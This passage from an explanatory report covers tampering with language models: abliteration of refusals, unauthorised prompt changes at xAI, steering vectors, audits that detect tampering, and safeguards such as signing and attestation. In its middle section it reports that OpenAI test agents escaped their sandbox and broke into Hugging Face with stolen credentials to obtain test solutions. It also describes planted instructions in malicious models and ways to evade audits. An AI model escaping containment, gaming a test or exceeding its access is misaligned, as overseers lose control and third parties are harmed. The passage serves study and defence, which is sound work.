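People also disagree about whether such models should be available. Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving these models away but agrees that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release. Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, would like a compromise that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

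In July 2026, Hugging Face needed a less restrictive model to investigate a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so its staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. This supports Woodward's point about defenders, but it doesn't show that they need abliterated models, since nothing suggests that anyone had removed GLM-5.2's refusals.

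### What a count of uploads shows

The figure of 6,500 shows that removing refusals has become routine and that altered models are easy to find, but it is a poor measure of how many people use them. People often repackage a model in several sizes and file formats, so one edit can account for many uploads, while a single popular upload can have thousands of users. The figure also leaves out paid services and models that people edit and keep private. It equals about 0.2% of the roughly 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November.

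Counts of uploads and downloads are poor evidence of harm from abliterated models. To link a crime to abliteration, an investigator would have to find out which model the offender used and whether the original model would have refused to help, and the counts show neither.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's refusal completely could therefore have added at most 36 percentage points in those tests, so buyers of the abliterated version may mostly be paying for convenience.

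Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and their results come from tests rather than real attacks. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do in cyberattacks. Most of that increase seems to come from releasing a capable model with weak safeguards, and abliteration adds to it only where those safeguards would have worked.

### Unauthorised instructions at xAI

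The two best-known cases of insiders changing a model's behaviour without permission happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In both cases, the insiders changed only the model's hidden instructions.

In February, users got Grok to display its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

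The second change was much easier to notice. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X, including posts about baseball, and users noticed the same day. xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not say who it was.

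xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The February change is close to the kind of sabotage this research might make possible. It made Grok's answers on one subject less truthful by hiding relevant evidence from the model, and it left Grok's other abilities alone. Banerjee and Aarne would probably call it subversion because it favoured particular people, although Babuschkin's account suggests no malicious plan. The employee didn't need to know anything about activations, and steering would have been a poor substitute for such a specific instruction.

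But the February change was also easy to prove once somebody looked, because the model could repeat the instruction. A model usually can't print a steering vector, and publishing the model's instructions wouldn't reveal one either.

People noticed the May change because it affected unrelated conversations. If Grok had raised the subject only when users asked about South Africa, they might have taken longer to suspect that anyone had tampered with it. Someone who steered a model on only one topic would risk being noticed in the same way if their topic detector also triggered on unrelated conversations.

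### AI agents inside Hugging Face

An outsider could try to alter models that other people use by breaking into a site that distributes them. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on computers, broke into Hugging Face, one such site, although no human attacker had sent them there.

OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and for these tests it had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack requests. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

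In its later technical report, OpenAI says that one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. Agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that agents in earlier tests had taken over one of its internal software services. It blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing two days later. It did not detect the activity it then linked to the break-in until 19 July.

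Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that the software it distributes was clean. It published a fuller account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the agents (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected to the test. The company says no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

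As far as Hugging Face could tell, the agents altered no hosted model. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions against reading too much into such findings, since gaining permission to change something is different from changing it, and both are different from getting the change to users. The agents gained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had reached users through its software. Its controls also blocked 84 attempts to access stored credentials and keys, although the agents obtained one collection of 136 keys.

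The reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. A change made with a user's stolen credentials could also look like an ordinary update by that user. But the agents wanted the answers to a test, and altering someone's model wouldn't have helped them get those.

The agents in this incident obtained working credentials for accounts that could publish on the platform, with no accomplice inside the company. Distributing an altered checkpoint is normally the hard part for an outsider, and an attacker who did want to do so might try the same route.

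### Malware in "uncensored" models

Other people have uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face without breaking in. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Despite the title, this isn't a count of victims, because someone may download a file without running it or download it several times.

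All five used GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two contained a program for taking control of Windows computers. The other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

At least four of the five had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. People looking for models without refusals often rely on uploaders they know nothing about, and attackers seem to be exploiting this. The demand that abliteration created has therefore already given criminals a way to reach victims, even though the attack requires no interpretability.

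In one of the two campaigns, the attacker also changed what the model told its users. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which is text and code that the software wraps around every prompt. The attacker first uploaded models with the malware hidden inside, and later altered the template so that the model would give users the command to unpack the malware. This is real sabotage of a model's output by someone who redistributes it, but as at xAI, the attacker changed the model's input, not its internal signals.

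By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site for distributing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The file's hash matched that of a file Düzgün had identified. Comparing hashes works well for finding copies of a file already found to be harmful, but it can't identify a harmful file that nobody has examined.

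### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents involved changing a model's features or directions to make it bluff, sound more certain or state falsehoods to its users, and no real case of that kind is well known. PoisonGPT came close, but it was a security company's demonstration that used fact editing to change a single fact.

The known cases were discovered because they left recognisable signs. Users read the February instruction at xAI and saw Grok's strange replies in May. Hugging Face had logs of the agents' actions, and Düzgün could search files for hidden programs and suspicious templates. A model edited to admit ignorance less often might show none of these signs, because its false answers would look like ordinary mistakes.

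A changed file hash wouldn't help much with redistributed models either, because anyone who downloads an abliterated or compressed version expects its weights to differ from the original's. Many abliterated models may also be slightly less truthful by accident, as all thirteen models in Arditi and colleagues' experiments were. If an uploader deliberately made one a little less truthful, that model would be hard to tell from the others.

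A simple calculation shows how little the absence of known cases might mean. Suppose that there have been n cases, and each had an independent chance p of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If there have been 20 cases and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability that none would have become public is about one in a million. If each had only a 5% chance, that probability is about 36% (0.95²⁰).

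Suppose someone starts by thinking it equally likely that there have been 20 cases or none. If each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, all 20 would stay hidden about 36% of the time, so hearing of none should lower their probability for the 20 cases only from 50% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 1), or about 26%. Nobody knows the real chance that a case becomes public, but it should be low for sabotage that works, because the saboteur chose the method to avoid notice. Companies that discover a case privately may also prefer not to publish it.

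A more reassuring explanation is that hardly anyone has tried to misuse these tools, because changing a prompt is easier and steering a model to bluff is still unpredictable. In the incidents so far, everyone who changed what a deployed model told its users did it with text, which fits this explanation well. But the record would look much the same if a few people had used subtler methods without being caught.

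## Tests of whether tampering can be detected

Testers can look for unreported tampering by inspecting a model's checkpoint, asking the model whether something has interfered with its activations, or checking its answers to test questions. Researchers have tried all three methods, but mostly to find models that had lost their refusal behavior or been steered towards an arbitrary concept.

### Inspecting the checkpoint

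A file hash can't distinguish abliteration from a harmless fine-tune. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, describes an audit that looks for abliteration in particular. It compares the uploaded checkpoint with a trusted copy of the original:

1. The auditor finds the refusal direction in the original, using 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects.
2. In each model, the auditor measures the gap between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. Dividing the uploaded model's gap by the original's gives the activation signal, which is near 1 if refusal is intact and near 0 if it is gone.
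3. The auditor subtracts the uploaded weights from the original ones. The difference is a sum of simple patterns with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The weight signal is the share that belongs to the strongest pattern, s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).
4. The auditor puts both signals on a common scale, by counting how many standard deviations each lies from the average of a reference group, and adds them. A low activation signal and a high weight signal both raise the score.

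In the toy model, suppose that harmful requests contain 7 units of the refusal direction r on average and harmless ones contain 2, a gap of 5. After abliteration both contain 0, so the gap is 0 and the activation signal is 0/5 = 0. The edit changed the weights by r(rᵀW), which is a single pattern, so the weight signal is 1. For an edit with patterns of strengths 3, 2 and 2, the weight signal would be 3²/(3² + 2² + 2²) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

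Hurtado tested the audit on 57 abliterated checkpoints and 37 harmless edits, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. The AUROC was 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen abliterated checkpoint scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. The activation signal alone reached 0.84, and the weight signal alone reached 0.90. With the best threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 abliterated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless edits.

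A harder version of the test used a threshold chosen without any models from the family being tested. The audit then caught 90% of the abliterated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two groups) of 0.89.

The two signals make different mistakes. The activation signal follows one direction, so it can miss edits from tools like Heretic that remove refusal along several, but the weight signal usually catches these edits. The weight signal can't distinguish removing refusal from adding it, and it was also at its maximum for a model edited to refuse more. The 37 harmless edits included no models of that kind, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher.

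False alarms would be a problem on a large platform even at the measured rate. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were abliterated, the audit would flag about 90 of them along with roughly 1,090 harmless ones. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged uploads manually rather than removing them automatically.

The audit also depends on having a trustworthy original for comparison. It can still work after an honest mix-up, since Hurtado detected an abliterated chat model even when comparing it with the base model instead of the chat original. But if uploaders can name an already altered model as the "original", the comparison is useless, which is one reason for developers to sign their files. A determined owner of the weights can also defeat the audit by training a model to pass it.

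### A scan that needs no original

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests a scanner that works in two stages. The first stage doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. It measures how many standard deviations separate the model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless prompts, and treats a small separation as a sign of missing safety training. The optional second stage compares the direction between the two groups with the same direction in the original model. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

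Messenger classified each of the 14 models using first-stage thresholds set on the other 13, and 10 of the results matched the model's label. One mismatch was an official Mistral chat model that the scanner flagged as unsafe. Nobody had tampered with it, but it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a short test. The scanner therefore measures a model's condition and can't show that somebody changed it.

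Two models that their uploaders called "abliterated" were quite different internally. In the Llama version, the separation had fallen from 5.7 to 3.3 standard deviations, and the first stage detected the weak separation. In the Gemma version, the separation had barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.5, although the model complied with every harmful request. Only the comparison with the original model showed that the direction had moved.

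Neither stage caught an "uncensored" fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B. Its separation was 5.5 and its direction was intact, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only how the last layers turn the model's activations into words. Asking the model a few harmful questions would have exposed the tampering.

On Hurtado's larger collection, with thresholds set on other model families, Messenger's two stages detected 35% and 42% of the abliterated checkpoints. The comparison comes from the developer of the rival method, but it suggests that a weight signal improves detection a lot when a trusted original is available.

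### Would these audits find lost honesty?

Both audits look for changes in how a model handles harmful requests, and Messenger lists deception among the problems the scanner doesn't cover. If someone removed the unknown-name direction from a model's weights, as Ferrando and colleagues did, to make it bluff, Hurtado's weight signal should respond, since the edit has the same form as abliteration. But the activation signal would probably stay near 1 and lower the combined score. An auditor who looked at the weight signal separately would see that someone had made a narrow edit, but not what it was for. Neither Hurtado nor Messenger tested this.

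AI systems may eventually inspect weights more flexibly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave AI systems the weights of small language models as plain text and asked them to find the malicious one without running any code. OpenAI's Astra found a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 23 of 28 runs on the easier task. The inspected models were tiny, however, and picking out a malicious model is easier than explaining what someone has done to it.

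### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

Since an audit of the checkpoint can't reveal steering, a tester might ask the running model whether it is being steered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models could answer this kind of question. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "bread" to the activations while the model answered.

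Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, reported the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one in 100 trials. A report of an injection was therefore good evidence of steering, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that no steering had occurred.

The explanation in the prompt also helped the model detect injections a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection. Ordinary users wouldn't know to ask about injected thoughts, so a steered model is unlikely to alert them.

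Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 words on two of the largest open-weight models. At the best settings, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B did so 32% of the time. Again there were no false alarms, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right word in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong word, it was "apple" 75% of the time. The models seem to detect that something is odd without being able to identify it, so their answers wouldn't tell an investigator what a saboteur had changed.

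Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect detection. At many settings, steered Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the more reliable settings, it answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more reports of injection than these effects could explain, but only at some settings.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answers "no" by default when asked whether its activations were steered. Some features respond to unusual activations and suppress the features that produce this "no". Claude's default of declining to answer questions works in a similar way. The ability to tell steered trials from normal ones appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Base models reported steering about as often in normal trials as in steered ones.

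Removing refusal raised the rate at which Gemma reported steering from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. Refusal training apparently teaches models to deny having internal states, which hides some of what they could report. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their steered models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in unsteered trials. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) notes that *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signals of this kind that the final layers suppress. A tester with access to the activations might therefore learn more by reading these signals than by asking the model.

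### Training models to report steering

Rivera and Africa trained seven chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report steering. In half of the examples for this task, they added a vector for one of 500 concepts and taught the model to name the concept. The other half included examples with misleading prompts, random vectors or no steering. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

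The second column of the table shows how often the models reported steering before and after this training. The last column comes from a separate test of whether they could resist being steered towards a wrong answer.

| Model | Reported steering, before → after training | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% → 94.8% | not tested |
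| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% → 86.9% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

None of the trained models reported steering in the 125 unsteered trials. With that few trials, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%. In separate runs with Gemma, Rivera and Africa saw false alarms 4 to 6% of the time.

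The training worked only for vectors similar to the ones it had used. Rivera and Africa used several other methods to compute vectors for the same kinds of concepts, and scaled them all to the same length. When a method's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with those used in training, Gemma detected at least 64% of them. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected 9% or fewer. Gemma also missed nearly all weak steering, but its detection rate rose to over 90% as the strength quadrupled.

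The researchers also trained the models to ignore random vectors, so the models can't be relied on to detect them. This training made sense for testing whether the models recognised concepts, but Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random vectors can weaken refusal. The detection test used concepts like "violin" and "justice" and included no vectors for bluffing or false confidence, so we don't know whether the models would report those.

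Training also damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K's math problems. Applying the trained changes at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised these scores to only 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models lost less accuracy, but the trained Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1% before training.

### Steering towards a chosen wrong answer

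The last column of the table comes from the researchers' test on PopQA. They chose 150 questions and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. For each pair, they computed a vector pointing towards the wrong answer, separately for the trained and untrained versions of each model. They made these vectors the same length as the concept vectors and applied them at six strengths, which gave 900 trials per version. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered with the paired wrong answer.

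On untrained models, this worked 14 to 33% of the time, averaged over all six strengths. That qualifies Bas and Novak's view that steering can change a model's inclinations but can't supply facts. A vector can sometimes make a model state one chosen falsehood, though it fails most of the time and each question needs its own vector. All six strengths were above zero, so some successes may be mistakes the models would have made without steering.

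The wrong-answer vectors worked better on every model trained to report steering than on its untrained version, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering tends to garble an untrained model's replies. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained versions stayed fluent but often gave the wrong answer, which is worse for users because a fluent wrong answer is harder to notice than an incoherent one.

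Rivera and Africa conclude that a model's ability to report steering doesn't help it correct its answers. An operator could still check for such reports and stop the model when one appeared. But a saboteur who controls the serving software could switch the steering off whenever someone asked the model about it.

### How many questions it takes

Checking the deployed model's answers works whatever method the saboteur used, but testers have to ask about the right things.

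Suppose a model gives false answers to 10% of questions. Someone raises this to 30% only on one topic, which accounts for 2% of users' questions. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 10.4%.

A tester knows the normal rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

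Here p₀ is the normal rate of false answers and p₁ is the altered rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the tester draws questions at random from everything users ask, p₁ is 0.104 and n is about 45,000. If the tester asks only about the affected topic, p₁ is 0.30 and n is about 24.

With 24 questions, a simple rule would be to investigate a model when at least 6 of its answers are false. An unaltered model would give that many false answers about 3% of the time, and the altered one about 77% of the time.

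A tester who doesn't know the topic can still do much better than random sampling by testing each topic separately. If there are 50 topics of equal size, asking 24 questions about each takes 1,200 questions. One or two unaffected topics will probably reach 6 false answers by chance, but a second round of questions would usually show that they are unaffected. This method fails if the saboteur's topic is much narrower than the tester's categories, because 24 questions about medicine may include none about the affected drug.

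A trusted copy of the original helps even more, if the two versions always give the same answers unless someone has tampered with one. In this example, tampering changes at least 0.4% of all answers, so 750 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer changes (1 − 0.996⁷⁵⁰). In practice, operators often have the model choose words with some randomness, and the harmless differences this produces would hide the one caused by tampering.

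### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In these calculations, the tester already knows to look for false answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which the auditor knows only that the model has some hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

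With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The most helpful tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little. Steering the target model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, although one might have expected it to make the model confess.

The investigator's success depended heavily on the behaviour and on how the researchers had trained it. The investigator found a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts using chat alone, because the preoccupation showed up in ordinary answers. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour.

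These results are more relevant to sabotage by fine-tuning than to steering, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained all the behaviours into the weights. A steered model might not have learned to deny anything, but it might also give the investigator less to find. Inventing citations is the closest of the 14 behaviours to bluffing, and none of them is a change in how often a model admits ignorance or how confident it sounds.

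### No audit for altered abstention or confidence

Nobody seems to have published an audit designed to detect whether someone has changed a language model's abstention or stated confidence. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) already describes this kind of attack, using a backdoor. When a prompt contains a trigger, the backdoor evens out the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers but keeps its top answer the same.

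The closest audit is for models that sort things into categories. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them, so they face long reviews instead. On loan data, the researchers lowered a model's confidence for a group that made up 2.2% of cases. Accuracy stayed at about 91.7%, but calibration error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points overall and reached 11 points among predictions at the targeted confidence level.

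Their audit measures the model's calibration on a set of reference cases. A cryptographic proof shows that the results come from the lender's actual model without revealing its weights. The audit became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the affected group from the reference cases, which is the sampling problem again. Poor calibration doesn't prove tampering, since it can also happen by accident.

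Extending this to language models would be difficult. The proof took up to about 333 seconds per image for the larger image classifiers, and language models are far bigger. Also, Rabanser and colleagues only lowered confidence, but someone who wanted users to trust false answers would raise it.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a language model's confidence and abstention to measure its quality, not to detect tampering. They tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers build into apps. The model stated about 99% confidence almost every time, and it confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. A classifier given 15 features that users can see, such as length and hedging, barely distinguished the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

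Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Apple's model. Only a comparison with an earlier measurement or a trusted copy could show whether somebody had made a model bluff this often.

Pandey and colleagues also cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% in their test by asking each question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed. This check might also protect users of a model that someone had steered to invent things, since the model would often invent something different each time. The check would be less useful against a vector that pushes the model towards one chosen wrong answer.

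A basic audit of how often a model abstains might not need many questions. Che and Li lowered Gemma's abstention rate on unknown names from 58% to about 41%. A tester who had recorded the original rate would need fewer than 70 questions about such names to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, by the formula above. Changes confined to one topic would take more work to detect. A company that never measures how often its model admits ignorance could miss even large changes.

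## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Audits are used to detect tampering after it has happened. Other safeguards are meant to prevent it or make it harder to hide, but each works against only some of the people who might alter a model.

| Safeguard | Whom it could stop | Who could get around it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Someone who alters a model after its release | Someone who alters it before signing or after loading | One successful test on a large model |
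| Hardware attestation | An employee who changes the serving software | An employee whose change gets approved | None of the steering studies tested it |
| Approval rules and logs | An employee acting alone | Colleagues working together, or anyone who can bypass the rules | At least one real failure |
| Hardened weights | People who remove refusal with automatic tools | Attackers who adapt or fine-tune | Many tests, but only on refusal |
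| Secrecy about methods | People who couldn't work out a method themselves | Skilled researchers | Only arguments |

### Signing the files

A file hash is more useful if people know who vouches for it. The publisher of a model can hash every file, list the hashes in a document called a manifest, and sign the manifest with a private key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check that the manifest is genuine and that the files match it.

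The manifest has to cover every part of the model. Some new models include a memory component, a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it reads. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in the 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing only the 0.019% of parameters that connect this table to the rest of the model. When given harmful requests from HarmBench, each wrapped in a jailbreak, the altered model complied with 47.8% if the prompt contained a secret phrase and 0.9% if it didn't.

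The researchers also wrote a program that compares a model's files with a signed manifest before loading them. It accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. The backdoor changed neither the main weights nor the memory table, so someone who checked only those would have missed it.

A single test is fairly convincing here because any edit to a file changes its hash. Deciding what to put in the manifest is harder. To protect a model's honesty, the manifest would have to cover the weights, adapters, chat template, hidden instructions, serving code, and any steering vectors with their strengths. The software should also refuse to load anything that isn't listed. Otherwise, someone could add a new steering vector without changing any listed file.

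A signature would have helped against PoisonGPT, because its makers couldn't have produced the real developer's signature. It helps much less with abliterated models, where it could identify only the uploader who made the file.

Signing also can't detect that a file was already harmful when it was signed, as Fogel and colleagues point out. The signature is still valid if an employee edits the checkpoint before the company signs it, or if a supplier signs a harmful steering vector. Signing doesn't reveal changes made in the machine's memory after the files pass the check, either.

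### Proving what is running

Hardware attestation extends the check from stored files to the running machine. In a typical design:

1. The processor hashes the software and the model as it loads them.
2. An auditor sends the machine a random number, so that it can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

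If an employee added steering code to the serving software, its hash would no longer match.

But if the approved software accepts steering vectors while it runs, an employee could supply one without changing any hash from step 1. The developer would have to remove that function from the production software or make it report every vector it accepts. An employee could also direct auditors to an attested machine and everyone else to a different one. To prevent this, each user's connection would have to use an encryption key that only the attested machine holds.

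Attestation proves which model is running but not that the model is honest, so a model fine-tuned to bluff will pass if its hash is on the approved list. The slower cryptographic audit by Rabanser and colleagues also measures the model's calibration. None of the steering studies tested attestation against a hidden vector, so the case for it is theoretical.

### Limiting what employees can do alone

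The simplest protection against insiders is to let fewer people change a production model. Suppose 200 employees can each change the model alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 10 employees, it is about 1%. The real odds are unknown, but the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

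Companies can also require a second person to approve every change. This works well for hidden instructions, but a reviewer can't judge a steering vector by reading it. The reviewer should ask for test results from before and after the change. These should show how often the model admits it doesn't know about invented things, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how it responds to jailbreaks. Someone other than the person proposing the change should choose the test questions, because Raj's experiments suggest that people can tune a vector to pass benchmarks they know about.

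Approval rules have already failed at least once, when someone bypassed xAI's review process to change Grok's instructions. A rule enforced by software is much stronger than one that employees are supposed to follow, though a senior executive might still be able to override it.

Logs make sabotage riskier to attempt and easier to investigate, though they don't prevent it. A useful log would record the hash and strength of every vector applied to a production model, any condition that switches it on, who requested and approved it, and when. The company should keep a copy where the requesters and approvers can't edit it. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in shows how much investigators can learn from such records.

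### What companies have promised

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

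According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter requires adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, says the appropriate measures depend on the applicable security goal and may include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats.

Most of these safeguards are designed to keep weights from leaking. Their limits on access would also hinder a saboteur, and the measures against insiders are directly relevant. But an engineer authorised to change the serving software could add a steering vector without stealing or releasing anything. Protecting unreleased weights also doesn't help people who download altered copies of open-weight models.

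Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company (which reports call either xAI or SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

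The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

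As reported, the controls concern what models do, such as gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. The reports don't mention which employees may change a model, or whether anyone must check that the running model matches the approved one. The accord's wording is broad enough for an auditor to examine both, but a company might meet every deadline without looking for hidden steering.

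### Open weights that resist abliteration

None of these controls applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The developer can hinder that person only before release, by making refusal harder to remove. Two defences from late 2026 try to do this by interfering with how attackers find the refusal direction.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a way to hide the refusal direction from attackers. The method edits a few of the model's neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal unrelated to refusal. An attacker who computes the usual difference of averages then finds mostly this decoy signal.

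In the toy model, suppose the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 4, 0), which lies along the refusal direction. The defence adds a decoy of 50 units to the third number on harmful prompts. The attacker now measures a difference of (3, 4, 50), whose cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.10. If a later layer adds a refusal signal of (3, 4, 0), ablating the attacker's direction removes only about 1% of that signal.

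Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that attackers measure. They train a small adapter to make harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the refusal direction, while also training the model to keep its original answers and refusals. The training reduces this quantity:

separability = (average for harmful − average for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

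If the averages are 7 and 2 and each variance is 1, the separability is 25/2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages to 5 and 4.5, it falls to 0.125. Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering the separability just by shrinking all its activations. The model still has to refuse harmful requests, so it must base its refusals on something that ablating this direction doesn't remove.

The table shows results for one model per defence. Heretic is the automatic tool mentioned earlier. The two studies measured success differently, so the numbers aren't comparable between rows.

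| Defence and model | Measure | Standard ablation, before → after | Heretic, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy Direction Optimization, Llama 3 8B | Attack success rate | 85.1% → 1.8% | 88.7% → 18.0% | 68.1% → 66.8% |
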